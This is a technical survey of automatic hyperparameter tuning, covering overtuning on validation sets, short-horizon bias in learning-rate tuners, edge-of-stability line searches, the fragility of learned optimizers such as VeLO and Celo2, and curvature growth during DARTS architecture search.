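Suppose a search starts at a test error of 20%, gets down to 15%, and then switches to a configuration with a slightly better validation score but a test error of 16%. It has lost one of the five percentage points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 1/5, or 0.2. If the final test error were 21%, the relative overtuning would be 1.2, and the search would have done worse than no tuning.

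The researchers reanalyzed seven public collections of tuning runs, all based on random search or grids. About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% had less than 0.1. In about 10%, overtuning was above 1, meaning the search ended with a configuration worse than the default or the first one it tried. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, because dividing by such a small improvement would give meaningless values.

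The collections differed widely. One had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs and had severe cases in more than 15%. The researchers examined one of these two in more detail, using 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. The datasets had only 500 to 5,000 examples. Several things affected the results:

- Longer searches were more likely to overtune, though the effect leveled off.
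- With 5,000 examples instead of 500, the odds of overtuning fell by about half.
- Averaging over repeated splits of the data, instead of using one validation set, reduced the odds by almost 40%.
- Flexible models, including neural networks, overtuned more than a simple linear one.
- Two Bayesian tuners overtuned slightly more often than random search, but by about a quarter less when they did.

*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) found only small gaps between validation and test results in searches of up to 200 trials. The two improved together, and no method needed to stop early.

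Overtuning concerns generalization error, a trained model's error on new data. Schneider and colleagues did not measure how close the chosen configurations were to divergence. A badly overtuned recipe may train without trouble on every seed, and B could have no overtuning, because its healthy runs are just as good on new data as on the validation set. Their results show that picking the best noisy score can undo the gains from tuning, particularly with little validation data. Language-model developers usually have plenty of validation data, but only more training runs would make B's failures easier to find.

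## Tuners that look only a few steps ahead choose learning rates that are too small

The best-documented error in automatic learning-rate tuning is choosing rates that are too small, although faster progress and lucky scores can both draw a search toward risky recipes. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, tuned learning rates with gradient-based meta-training and found that the outer loop chose rates that were orders of magnitude too small. They named the effect short-horizon bias. The horizon is the number of training steps after which the outer loop scores a run. It has to be short in this kind of tuning because the recipe can need thousands of updates, and each one requires another run of the inner loop. Horizons of about 100 steps were typical at the time.

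### Why a short horizon favors small steps

Wu and colleagues explain the bias with a quadratic loss whose minimum shifts at random from step to step, which imitates the noise from random batches. With a single direction of curvature a, the best learning rate for the next step is

η = (1/a) · squared error / (squared error + noise variance)

where the error is the distance from the true minimum and the noise variance measures how far the minimum shifts. Far from the minimum, the rate is close to 1/a. Once the squared error has shrunk to the size of the noise variance, the best rate is half that, because a larger step would mostly follow the noise. In this one-direction case, choosing the best rate for each step also gives the best long run.

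A network's loss is steep in some directions and flat in others, but training usually uses one base learning rate for all of them. The steep directions reach their noise level early, and lowering the rate at that point reduces the loss quickly. But it also nearly stops progress along the flat directions, where the weights are still far from the minimum.

The curvatures of 100 and 1 from the earlier quadratic, with its threshold of 0.02, show the conflict. Suppose the gradient noise in each direction has a variance equal to the curvature, as in Wu and colleagues' simulation. Each step then changes a direction's contribution to the loss as follows:

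new contribution = (1 − ηa)² × old contribution + ½(ηa)²

At η = 0.01 the steep direction settles at a contribution of 0.5, all of it noise. If the flat direction still contributes 1, three ways to continue give these losses:

| Learning rate from here on | Loss after 10 steps | Loss after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 throughout | 1.06 | 0.58 |
| 0.01 for 280 steps, then 0.001 | 1.32 | 0.04 |

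A tuner that looks ten steps ahead would immediately cut the learning rate to 5% of the threshold. After 300 steps, the loss would be about fifteen times higher than if the tuner had waited until near the end to make the same cut.

Wu and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,000 directions for 250 steps, tuning momentum as well as the learning rate. Choosing the best values for each step in turn gave a final loss of 63.86, compared with 42.19 for the best fixed values and 4.25 for a schedule tuned to minimize the final loss.

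They had to limit the learning rate when tuning that last schedule. Without the limit, the search found schedules that let the loss grow very large during training, which would be unstable on a realistic problem. The longer horizon removed the bias toward small steps but let the outer loop move toward instability, as it did in Naganuma and colleagues' linear regression.

The bias requires both noise and uneven curvature. When Wu and colleagues removed the noise, the schedule tuned step by step matched the one tuned for the end of training. This is why short budgets had the opposite effect on the noiseless quadratic discussed earlier and favored a learning rate just below the threshold.

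### Short horizons in real networks

Wu and colleagues then tuned the learning-rate schedule of a small network that classified handwritten digits, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The schedule had two tuned settings, the initial rate and an exponent that set how quickly the rate decayed. The exponent tuned for 100 steps was more than a hundred times the one tuned for 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for 20,000, although the difference in classification error was less extreme.

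They also adjusted the rate during training by looking five steps ahead. From widely varying starting values, the tuner soon reduced the rate so far that progress became very slow. The researchers had given the outer loop far more computation than would be practical so that it would optimize its score well, so a poor search doesn't explain the result. A weaker search might have done less damage by stopping before it reached the rate with the best score.

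Predicting the next few steps more accurately wouldn't solve the problem. *Adaptive Gradient Geometry with Memory* (2026) points out that a rule that plans two steps ahead can fall short over a longer run even if it predicts both steps exactly. Learned optimizers have a related problem. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) attributes it to restarting every inner run from random weights, so that meta-training covers too little of the later steps.

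### Line search and the greedy rule

Short-sighted tuning can fail for reasons other than noise. *Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024) studied two classical tuners that choose a new learning rate at every step. It tested them in full-batch training, which has no batch noise.

The first is a line search. It tries a learning rate and shrinks it until

loss after the step ≤ loss before − c · η · (gradient length)²

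where c is 0.0001 or zero. In other words, every step must lower the loss. The second tuner, the greedy rule, approximates the loss along the gradient by a parabola and steps to the bottom:

η = 1 / (curvature along the gradient)

Both tuners worked well on a linear model, but on neural networks they did worse than a well-chosen constant learning rate. Line search was sometimes ahead early on but then stalled. In one set of runs, the learning rate fell by three orders of magnitude while the sharpness kept climbing. The product of the two stayed just below 2, so these runs never crossed the local stability threshold.

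Roulet and colleagues explain the decline with the self-correction model described earlier. A tuner that always stays below the threshold damps the swings that would push the sharpness back down, so nothing opposes progressive sharpening. As the sharpness rises, the tuner has to lower the learning rate again.

If a tuner holds the learning rate at 1.9 divided by the sharpness, the swing shrinks by 10% at every step and soon disappears. With a starting sharpness of 200 and progressive sharpening as strong as in the earlier numerical example, the sharpness doubles after about 315 steps and reaches ten times its starting value after about 10,400. By then the learning rate has fallen from 0.0095 to 0.00095. A constant rate of 0.01 would have kept the sharpness near 200.

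Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, saw the same rise in sharpness and fall in learning rate when they trained image classifiers with a line search that required the loss to fall at every step. Avoiding the local threshold can therefore lead a network into sharper regions. If someone resumed such a run at an ordinary learning rate, the sharpness would be far above the new threshold, and the weights might diverge before self-correction could take effect. Neither paper tested this, but the possibility means that small learning rates during a run don't guarantee that its checkpoints will tolerate a change of recipe.

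### Holding training at the edge on purpose

Roulet and colleagues designed a tuner called Curvature Dynamics Aware Tuning (CDAT) that multiplies the greedy rate by a scale factor σ. For plain gradient descent,

η = σ / (curvature along the gradient)

At σ = 1 this is the greedy rule. At σ = 2 the step crosses to the other side of the parabola and ends at the same height, so the predicted improvement is zero. For any σ, the predicted improvement is σ(2 − σ) times that of the greedy step, so above σ = 2 the step is predicted to raise the loss.

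In full-batch training, σ = 2 nevertheless always did better than σ = 1, and it matched or beat a tuned constant rate. The sharpness did not climb, and in some runs it fell slightly, so CDAT could gradually raise the learning rate, much like an automatic warm-up. Conventional schedules could still do better than CDAT.

The researchers also compared single steps of the two rules, starting from the same weights at points throughout training. The greedy step lowered the loss more, regardless of which rule had produced those weights. An outer loop that scored single steps would therefore choose σ = 1 every time, even though σ = 2 gives the better run.

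CDAT also gives some evidence that good recipes lie close to failure. Setting the factor σ to 2.0625 worked better than 2 in all but one of the test problems, while 2.5 generally caused divergence. The best factor tested was usually within about 20% of one that made training diverge. A search over σ would stop near that boundary if it scored complete runs, but well below it if it scored single steps.

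The threshold for such a tuner depends on which curvature it uses. When the researchers divided by the sharpness itself, a factor of 2 worked poorly and a factor of 3 worked well, because the steps do not point exactly along the steepest direction.

Galli and colleagues reached the edge of stability by changing only the acceptance test. Their line search compares the new loss with a reference value that may be higher than the current loss, so it can accept a step that temporarily increases the loss. It also doubles the learning rate when the first step it tries is accepted. With this version, full-batch training was at the edge of stability from the start, and the sharpness often fell to the lowest value possible for the network.

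Such low sharpness was a problem when it came too early. Some runs spent many iterations in very flat regions where the gradient almost vanishes, and learned little. Capping the learning rate kept them in slightly sharper regions and made failed runs succeed. The failed runs had not diverged, so a search that checked only for exploding losses would have missed the problem.

### What changes with small batches

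The greedy rule does much better with random batches, which most training uses. Roulet and colleagues found that the best scale factor σ falls as the batch gets smaller, and at some batch sizes σ = 1 beat σ = 2. Line searches could match or beat a constant learning rate, as earlier work had also found.

Roulet and colleagues offer two explanations. Progressive sharpening is weaker with small batches, so a tuner loses less by suppressing self-correction. A line search on one batch also tends to choose a higher learning rate than a line search on all the data, so a rate that is cautious for that batch may put the run at the stability threshold of the full loss. CDAT lost most of its advantage in these experiments and often did no better than an ordinary schedule.

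Wu and colleagues had seen a more extreme case of the second effect. They changed their five-step tuner to use the same batch for all five steps, hoping that removing the noise would stop it from choosing rates that were too small. The tuner then chose very large rates, and training became unstable. A tuner that looks only a few steps ahead can therefore choose rates that are too small or too large, depending on whether its trial steps include the noise of real training.

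### Recent automatic tuners

In *Directional Curvature from Armijo Backtracking*, R and Frochte (2026) train with Adam and use line search to prevent divergence. Once before training and nine more times in the first 50 steps, they test how large a step still lowers the loss. They then cap the learning rate at twice the smallest step accepted. The repeated tests matter for language models because the curvature in a GPT-2 run rose substantially within the first five steps.

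On a standard image task, Adam without a cap diverged at every learning rate of 0.1 or above. With a cap based on a single test before training, accuracy stayed between 79% and 83% for requested rates from 0.001 to 3. The cap doesn't guarantee a useful result or stability for every seed. A text classifier with a high requested rate didn't diverge, but its accuracy was no better than chance. In one simple network, 2 of 13 runs diverged even with repeated tests, depending on the order of the batches. R and Frochte also tried tuners that kept adjusting the rate throughout training, but these gave no reliable extra benefit.

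Another group of tuners estimates the right scale for the learning rate from the gradients and the distance the weights have moved. For certain convex problems, theory gives the best constant rate for a run of K steps as

η = D / (G√K)

where D is the distance from the starting point to the solution and G is a limit on the size of the gradient. The tuner can estimate D and G as it goes, but someone still has to choose K. Kasimbeg, Roulet and colleagues (2025), in *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?*, tested such "learning-rate-free" methods on eight varied training tasks. Good results still required a training horizon or a decay schedule, and the best methods finished slightly behind a version of Adam with one fixed set of values for all tasks. One of the most promising, Prodigy, diverges easily without an added warm-up safeguard.

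Tuners that look only a few steps ahead do not always choose learning rates that are too small. Hypergradient descent, a 25-year-old method, adjusts the rate after each step in the direction that would have made that step better. In Roulet and colleagues' full-batch tests, it matched a tuned constant rate, although the sharpness still rose slowly. The method also has a reputation for instability. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (Chu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains this instability and proposes ways to fix it, with experiments on convex problems.

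### When short runs choose rates that are too high

In the two-direction example, a constant rate of 0.01 has a lower loss than 0.001 only from about step 40 to step 370. After that, the lower rate has reduced the loss in the flat direction enough that noise in the steep direction determines which rate has the lower total loss. A search that compared these two constant rates over 300 steps would pick 0.01, but after 2,000 steps that rate would have eleven times the loss of 0.001. Lengthening the horizon can therefore lead a search that would have chosen too low a rate to choose one that is too high.

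Language-model developers usually face the second error, because each of their short trials is a complete run with its own decay, which removes much of the noise that would otherwise make a high rate look bad. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues, 2024) found that the best peak rate fell steadily with longer training. For a model with 50 million parameters, it was 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens and 0.000214 at 400 billion, about a seventh as high. The best rate fell more slowly in models with at least 760 million parameters, where their fitted rule implies that a run 16 times as long needs about 40% of the original rate.

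A learning rate that works in a short run can also make a long run diverge. Two of Bjorck and colleagues' small models diverged at the highest rate when trained on 800 billion tokens, though that rate had worked in shorter runs. These models used qk-layernorm and a warm-up of at least 1,000 steps, both chosen to prevent divergence.

Studies differ on how much the best learning rate falls as training gets longer. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it fell roughly with the square root of the number of steps, while *Let's Scale Step by Step* reports only a slight decline in mixture-of-experts models trained on up to 100 billion tokens.

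In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) derive two patterns, which they call the hard and easy phases, from a linear model trained on random batches. In the hard phase, the flat directions hold so much of the remaining error that the best schedule stays at the stability limit for most of the run and decays only near the end. In the easy phase, noise matters more, and the best peak rate falls further below the limit as the run gets longer. For one set of values they use, the best peak rate for a run 16 times longer is about 30% as large. Their image classifiers followed the hard-phase pattern, and their GPT-2-style models followed the easy-phase pattern. This suggests that short trials of a language model will favor rates closer to the limit than is best for a long run, although the curvature in their linear model is fixed and cannot self-correct.

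Whole learning-rate schedules transfer from short runs to longer ones no better than single rates do. Mlodozeniec and colleagues divided a small language model's training into 16 intervals and tested 4,842 schedules in which the learning rate either stayed the same or dropped after each interval. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer run, so a tuner that extends the best short schedule cannot find the best long one.

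Short trials can also lead tuners to reject a long warm-up, which is a safeguard at high peak learning rates. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, trained language models with up to 350 million parameters using different peak rates and warm-up lengths. At high peak rates, a longer warm-up could do worse early on but reach a lower loss later. In a quadratic, this happens because the warm-up passes through lower rates, which make fast progress in steep directions that improve slowly at the peak rate. The best 128,000-step runs spent 23% to 39% of their steps on warm-up.

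A search based on short runs would choose a much shorter warm-up, which would also reduce the recipe's stability margin, as Xie and colleagues' rule implies. Topollai and Choromanska reduced this error by fitting a formula to how the loss changed with warm-up length during the first 32,000 steps. They used the formula to choose warm-ups for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps, and the loss was on average within 0.0016 of the loss from the best warm-up tested. The average gap was 0.0126 when the warm-up was always about 10% of the run.

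## Learned optimizers that fail outside their training conditions

The tuners described so far adjust a few settings of a human-designed optimizer, but meta-training can also produce the entire update rule. These learned optimizers often beat a carefully tuned Adam under the conditions they were meta-trained in, but many diverge on longer runs or larger networks.

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, built a fairly typical one. It is a neural network with one hidden layer of 32 units and about 1,000 parameters of its own. For each weight of the network in training, it takes in the weight's value, its gradient, several running averages of its past gradients and the step number. It puts out a direction d and a log learning rate m, and the weight changes as follows:

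new weight = old weight − d · e^m

Nothing in this formula makes the step point downhill or keeps it short. Meta-training has to find parameters that do both.

### Why the outer gradient explodes

To improve those parameters, the outer loop needs the outer gradient, which measures how the result of a training run would change with each of them. One way to get it is to record every step of the run and differentiate back through all of them. Metz and colleagues show what goes wrong in the simplest case, plain gradient descent with the learning rate η as its only trainable parameter. On a parabola of curvature a, each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηa, so after t steps

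loss = ½a · (1 − ηa)^(2t) · (starting error)²

outer gradient = −a²t · (1 − ηa)^(2t−1) · (starting error)²

In the earlier example with a curvature of 20 and a threshold of 0.1, a starting error of 1 gives these outer gradients:

| Learning rate | After 20 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.3 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.099 | 3,600 | 720 |
| 0.101 | 17,000 | 2.1 million |
| 0.11 | 9.8 million | 2.3 × 10²⁰ |

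All of these gradients are positive, so an outer loop that follows them will lower the learning rate, moving the search away from clearly unstable settings. But near the threshold, the gradient is a poor guide to how far to move. In the 100-step runs, the same outer step size that lowers the rate from 0.099 to 0.098 would lower it from 0.101 to about −2.8.

Averaging over many tasks doesn't solve this. Suppose the learning rate is 0.099, and 99 tasks have a curvature of 20 while one has a curvature of 20.4. Only that task is unstable, but after 100 steps it contributes more than 96% of the total outer gradient.

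In real networks, even the direction of the outer gradient can be misleading. Metz and colleagues trained a two-layer network with Adam for 40 steps at 100 learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, with all randomness fixed. The runs stayed close at first, then separated, so rates within about 1% of each other produced very different networks. The outer loss has near-discontinuities in such places, much like the fractal boundary described earlier.

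Not every learned optimizer is this sensitive. In *Gradients are Not All You Need*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) used a learned optimizer to train small networks on handwritten digits and varied the optimizer's parameters along a line. The variance of the outer gradient grew modestly with the length of the run at some points on the line and exponentially at others. They chose this line from ten candidates because it showed the problem clearly, and many random directions gave a flat, well-behaved outer loss.

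Noisy gradients can also drive meta-training toward safer rules. *Learn2Hop* (2021) describes learned optimizers that search for low-energy arrangements of atoms. When two atoms came too close, the energy spiked and the resulting outer gradients destabilized meta-training, even with clipping. The noise in these gradients also tended to push the learned rule back toward something like gradient descent, which is simple and stable but missed the better arrangements.

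### Scoring a neighbourhood of optimizers

Many researchers kept the outer gradient manageable by differentiating through short segments of a run, which brings back the short-horizon bias described in the previous section. In a 2019 experiment, Metz and colleagues meta-trained Adam's learning rate, starting from 0.001, which was close to the best value. Short segments lowered the rate and worsened the loss, while segments of 1,000 or 10,000 steps raised the rate and improved the loss.

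They smoothed the outer loss by averaging it over many slightly perturbed copies of the optimizer. A method called evolution strategies can estimate the gradient of this average from the loss values alone. It perturbs the optimizer's parameters in a random direction and in the opposite one, trains a network with each version, and moves toward the version that did better. It never differentiates through the training run, so the long product of multipliers doesn't appear.

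Metz and colleagues combined the evolution strategies estimate with the differentiated gradient, giving more weight to whichever was less noisy. At the start of meta-training, the differentiated gradient had a variance about five orders of magnitude lower than that of evolution strategies. Later its variance was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, while that of evolution strategies had stayed constant.

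This could be a sign that meta-training moved the optimizer toward instability, because the differentiated gradient becomes very noisy when small disturbances grow during the inner loop. However, longer segments also make the gradient noisier, and the researchers consider short segments sufficient early in meta-training, so a change in segment length could explain some or all of the growth. An optimizer can also be very sensitive to small disturbances without being close to failure, if the runs end at different weights that all work well.

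With blurring, an optimizer scores worse if small changes to its parameters make training diverge. The outer loop therefore favors optimizers that tolerate such changes, though this tolerance may not protect them on a longer run or a larger network.

### Building stability into the optimizer

Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, extended the analysis to many weights and noisy gradients, still on a quadratic loss. The multiplier 1 − ηa then becomes a matrix:

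A = I − (αI + P)H

Here H is the Hessian, I is the identity matrix, and P is the part that meta-training learns. The nominal term, an ordinary gradient descent step that Harrison and colleagues add to the learned step, has learning rate α.

After t steps, the average weights are A^t times the starting weights. The loss at step t is therefore a polynomial of degree 2t in A, and the outer gradient has degree 2t − 1. If all the eigenvalues of A have absolute values below 1, the powers of A shrink. If any eigenvalue has an absolute value above 1, the loss grows without limit as the run gets longer, and the size and variance of the outer gradient generally do too.

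Their first theorem gives the range in which the optimizer doesn't diverge, assuming that P has real eigenvalues:

−α ≤ smallest eigenvalue of P

largest eigenvalue of P ≤ 2/sharpness − α

The upper limit is the local stability threshold, applied to the nominal and learned steps together. The lower limit prevents the optimizer from moving uphill in any direction. With a sharpness of 20 and no nominal term, the eigenvalues of P must lie between 0 and 0.1. An untrained optimizer with small random outputs around zero will probably violate the lower limit. With a nominal term of α = 0.03, the range becomes −0.03 to 0.07, which has the same width but leaves room on both sides of zero. However, the largest learned steps allowed are smaller.

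In simulations on the quadratic, a well-chosen nominal term made the eigenvalues smaller and the outer gradient less noisy. Meta-training then nearly reached the best possible result in under 1,000 outer steps. With a poor choice, meta-training could take 100 times as long or fail.

Harrison and colleagues applied these lessons to an existing black-box optimizer, a network with only 197 parameters, and called the result STAR. They made three main changes:

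- They added a nominal term based on Adam and a form of momentum, with a learned size.
- They applied strong weight decay to the optimizer's own parameters during meta-training, which keeps the learned steps small and so guards the upper limit.
- They divided the learned step by a running measure of gradient size, as Adam does. In the theory, an idealized version of this preconditioning replaces 2/sharpness in the upper limit with 2/√sharpness. At a sharpness of 100, that raises the limit from 0.02 to 0.2 before subtracting α.

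The outer loop scored each run by its average loss over the first 2,000 steps. The black-box optimizer diverged past that point, whereas STAR still worked on runs almost a hundred times as long. After meta-training on one small network that classified images of clothing, STAR also trained a transformer with 175 times as many parameters for five times as many steps. The black-box optimizer diverged on this task and three other new ones. STAR kept lowering the loss on all four, provided the researchers had chosen the right strength of weight decay for its meta-training.

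STAR did at least as well as the black-box optimizer on the score both were meta-trained to improve, and it learned faster. A good score therefore did not require the black-box optimizer's fragility. The score didn't include anything after step 2,000, so the outer loop did not penalize later failures.

### VeLO beyond 20,000 steps

Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *VeLO*, instead tried to cover as many conditions as possible by meta-training one optimizer on a very wide range of tasks. This took about 4,000 TPU-months, or months of computing on one of Google's AI chips. VeLO has no settings to tune. For each block of weights, a larger network generates the tiny network that updates the individual weights, using summary statistics, the training loss and the fraction of the run completed. The outer loop ran each task to the end and used evolution strategies to improve the optimizer's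 final training loss. On all 83 tasks in the main benchmark, VeLO trained faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate.

VeLO was originally meta-trained on runs of 200 to 20,000 steps. It did poorly on longer runs, so its developers continued meta-training with runs of up to 200,000 steps. This dramatically improved the results, but VeLO still did poorly on very long runs. On a task of predicting crystal energies, it was far better than the tuned baseline up to about 150,000 steps. At 200,000 steps or more, it fell behind the baseline, and its results got worse in absolute terms.

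VeLO also had trouble with large models. It fell behind tuned optimizers on models above roughly 500 million parameters, and only a few of its meta-training tasks were even 5% that size. On a language model with 8 billion parameters, it was unstable and did worse than Adafactor, a relative of Adam, even though Adafactor ran with untuned settings and a quarter of the batch size.

Many runs of a much smaller language model, with 100 million parameters, also diverged. They diverged because the activations, the numbers passed from layer to layer, grew too large for the number format to represent accurately. A tiny amount of weight decay fixed this. The failure resembles the late rounding errors that Chen and colleagues found, and it can occur even when the learned steps aren't near the local stability threshold.

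VeLO also struggled to resume training, a kind of fragility that may not show up in ordinary runs. Its meta-training runs always started from random weights and ended at a planned step. On 620 tasks, the team split a 20,000-step run into two parts and compared ways to continue after the first. Letting the step count run past the planned end gave the worst final loss in 52% of cases, and in the examples they examined the loss tended to rise slowly. Restarting VeLO from scratch on the partly trained weights often caused a large loss spike followed by a partial recovery.

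### More recent learned optimizers

Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, made stability their main goal and let the user set the learning rate. Their optimizer, Celo2, learns the direction of each update and the relative sizes of its parts, and a fixed formula rescales the update to a standard overall size. Meta-training took 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny image classifiers, with runs of at most 2,000 steps. Celo2 then trained an image model stably for 50,000 steps and a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the networks used in meta-training.

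Moudgil and colleagues say an earlier version of Celo2 failed on large tasks because it learned the learning-rate schedule as well as the update rule. This suggests that step size transfers worse than the other parts of a learned optimizer. Celo2 still needs a safe learning rate, since the researchers tried seven rates for each task and reported the best. They also trained the language models in 32-bit precision to avoid confusing instabilities caused by the optimizer with those caused by lower-precision formats. An image model trained without instability in BF16, but that doesn't show how Celo2 would behave in an ordinary large language-model run.

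*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (July 2026) describes ELO, a more direct way to extend the horizon. After each inner run, ELO saves the state with the lowest loss, since the loss levels off or diverges after that point. Most later runs (80% in the chosen setup) start from a saved state instead of random weights, so the outer loop uses more of its compute on the part of training where the optimizer fails.

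On its own, this change destabilized meta-training because the optimizer encountered the difficult late steps before it had learned to make reliable updates. ELO therefore first trains the learned optimizer to imitate an expert, either AdamW or Muon. The expert's updates drive the early inner runs, and the learned optimizer gradually takes over. Imitation alone stabilized meta-training, and adding the saved states improved long runs further.

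The researchers applied ELO to Celo2 and to the black-box design from which Harrison and colleagues built STAR. These are the accuracies on ImageNet, a standard image dataset, after 50,000 steps of training:

| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |
| Black-box design | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| Black-box design with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |

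The black-box design improved by 43 percentage points on the second network. Much of its weakness therefore came from how it had been meta-trained. Celo2 with ELO also beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon had the lowest loss at 1.3 billion. The researchers acknowledge that their optimizers still generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones, and suggest meta-training on larger tasks.

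### Whether meta-training moves toward the threshold

These failures show that learned optimizers can be fragile when applied to longer runs, larger models and new starting points, but not that meta-training moved them toward the local stability threshold. An optimizer can fail on a new task because it steps in a direction that increases the loss, lets activations grow or receives a step count outside the range it was trained on. Any of these could happen even if meta-training had steadily increased its stability margin on the original tasks.

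Metz and colleagues remarked in 2021 that "running optimization most generally moves one towards regions of instability", citing earlier work but not testing the claim themselves. Sohl-Dickstein, whose similar remark about meta-training appears at the start of this report, co-authored the 2019 paper as well as STAR and VeLO, so the two remarks probably draw on much of the same experience.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020) came closest to a direct measurement in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*. They meta-trained an optimizer on random linear regression problems, whose losses are quadratic, and found that it had learned to imitate ordinary momentum. They approximated its behavior with linear equations to calculate its effective learning rate and momentum throughout meta-training. Both ended at the values the researchers had mathematically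 derived as best for these problems.

On the earlier quadratic with curvatures from 1 to 100, the standard formulas for heavy-ball momentum put the best learning rate at 99% of its stability threshold, as for plain gradient descent. A rule for many quadratics has to stay further below the threshold on most of them, because the sharpest ones limit the learning rate. This experiment supports the idea that meta-training finds the fastest settings, which on a quadratic are nearly unstable. It can't show what happens in networks, where the sharpness adjusts to the learning rate.

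The same study found that meta-training also produces safeguards. The learned optimizers limited their response to very large gradients, much like gradient clipping, and lowered their learning rates after several large gradients in a row. Their lowest rates were about equal to the best fixed rate for momentum. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that a fixed rate has to be low enough for training to survive an occasional large gradient, whereas a learned optimizer can use a higher rate the rest of the time.

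The strength of an optimizer's clipping depended on its training task. The one trained on linear regression hardly clipped, while the one trained on a curved valley with steep sides clipped much more. A safeguard fitted to the gradients of one task may be too weak for another, so an optimizer that meta-training made safer on its training task could still be fragile on other tasks.

VeLO's meta-training comes closer to showing drift in real networks. After the team switched to mid-sized problems, the worst results on 67 evaluation tasks began to diverge. The team returned to an earlier version of the optimizer and continued with twice as many tasks in each outer step. They probably suspected noise in the outer gradient, since they enlarged the batch, but a steady pull toward instability could look similar. They noticed the problem because they tracked the weakest results as well as the typical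 ones, and they often used the 10th percentile to guide development.

VeLO's outer loop also limited the penalty for such failures. It rescaled each task's outer gradient to the same length before averaging, because losses differ widely in scale across tasks. This stops one unstable task from dominating the update, but a task on which training diverges then influences the update no more than one with a slightly disappointing loss.

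Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023), in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers*, measured the updates a learned optimizer makes. They trained the optimizer on 200-step runs, and on two of three kinds of small network the loss began to rise after about step 500. Its updates were largest at the start of a run and then came to resemble Adam's. They varied more between batches than Adam's did but had fewer extreme values, which the researchers interpret as a stabilizing effect. These measurements don't show how close the optimizer was to the stability threshold, because the effect of a large update depends on the curvature in its direction.

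No published study seems to have tracked how the sharpness of networks trained by a learned optimizer changes during meta-training. The 2/η threshold doesn't apply directly, since most learned optimizers have no single learning rate. But Lee and Lee's measure of curvature along the actual step and Kalra and colleagues' critical sharpness could both be adapted to any update rule.

Either measure would give the distance to the local threshold. One could find the stability margin by multiplying all of a learned optimizer's steps by a constant and raising that constant until full runs fail. Repeating this for versions saved at different points in meta-training would test directly for drift. The experiment should be feasible with an optimizer that takes only a few GPU-hours to meta-train.

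## Architecture search that settles on sharp optima

Researchers have tracked the curvature of the validation loss with respect to the architecture during DARTS, a form of architecture search. As the search went on, this curvature rose and the resulting architectures got worse. This curvature is different from the sharpness that sets the learning-rate threshold, so the result bears on whether a recipe tolerates small changes but is not direct evidence about whether training diverges.

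### How DARTS picks an architecture

Earlier architecture searches trained many separate networks. One based on reinforcement learning took 2,000 GPU-days, and an evolutionary one took 3,150. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) cut this to a few GPU-days by training a single network that contains all the options.

The network is a stack of copies of a small "cell", which consists of nodes joined by edges. Each edge needs one operation. The candidates include convolutions (learned filters), pooling, and a skip connection, which passes its input on unchanged. During the search, every edge applies all the candidates and mixes the results:

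output of edge = sum of (share × output) over all candidates

The shares come from applying softmax to a set of adjustable numbers called the architecture weights. If two candidates have architecture weights of 1.0 and 0.5, their shares are 62% and 38%.

The outer loop adjusts the architecture weights by gradient descent on the validation loss, while the inner loop trains the network weights on the training loss. Finishing a training run before every outer step would take far too long, so DARTS alternates between one step of each. At the end, it keeps the candidates with the largest shares, discards the rest, and retrains the resulting architecture from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network had a test error of 2.76%, close to that of an evolutionary search that used about a thousand times as much compute.

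### Curvature that rises during the search

Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, found simple problems on which DARTS fails. They shortened the list of candidate operations to make four smaller search spaces and tested each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). In three of the spaces, DARTS filled most edges with skip connections, which have no trainable weights, even though these spaces were subsets of the original and should have been easier. In the fourth, each edge offered a convolution or an operation that replaces its input with random noise. On CIFAR-10, DARTS picked the noise for five of the eight operations in its main cell.

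The outer loop kept reducing the validation error of the mixed network, as intended. Every five epochs (passes through the training data), the researchers took the architecture that DARTS would have selected at that point and trained it from scratch. But after a certain point, the test error of these architectures rose. In another search space, with only 81 architectures, DARTS came close to the best one and then moved away from it at around epoch 40.

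Zela and colleagues suspected a sharp optimum, so they computed the Hessian of the validation loss with respect to the architecture weights and tracked its largest eigenvalue, the outer curvature. This eigenvalue rose together with the test error. Across 24 architectures from one of the search spaces on CIFAR-10, their correlation was 0.867.

Outer curvature also rises in other search spaces. In *Stabilizing Differentiable Architecture Search via Perturbation-based Regularization*, Chen and Hsieh (2020) ran DARTS and three related methods for 100 epochs, and the outer curvature grew more than tenfold.

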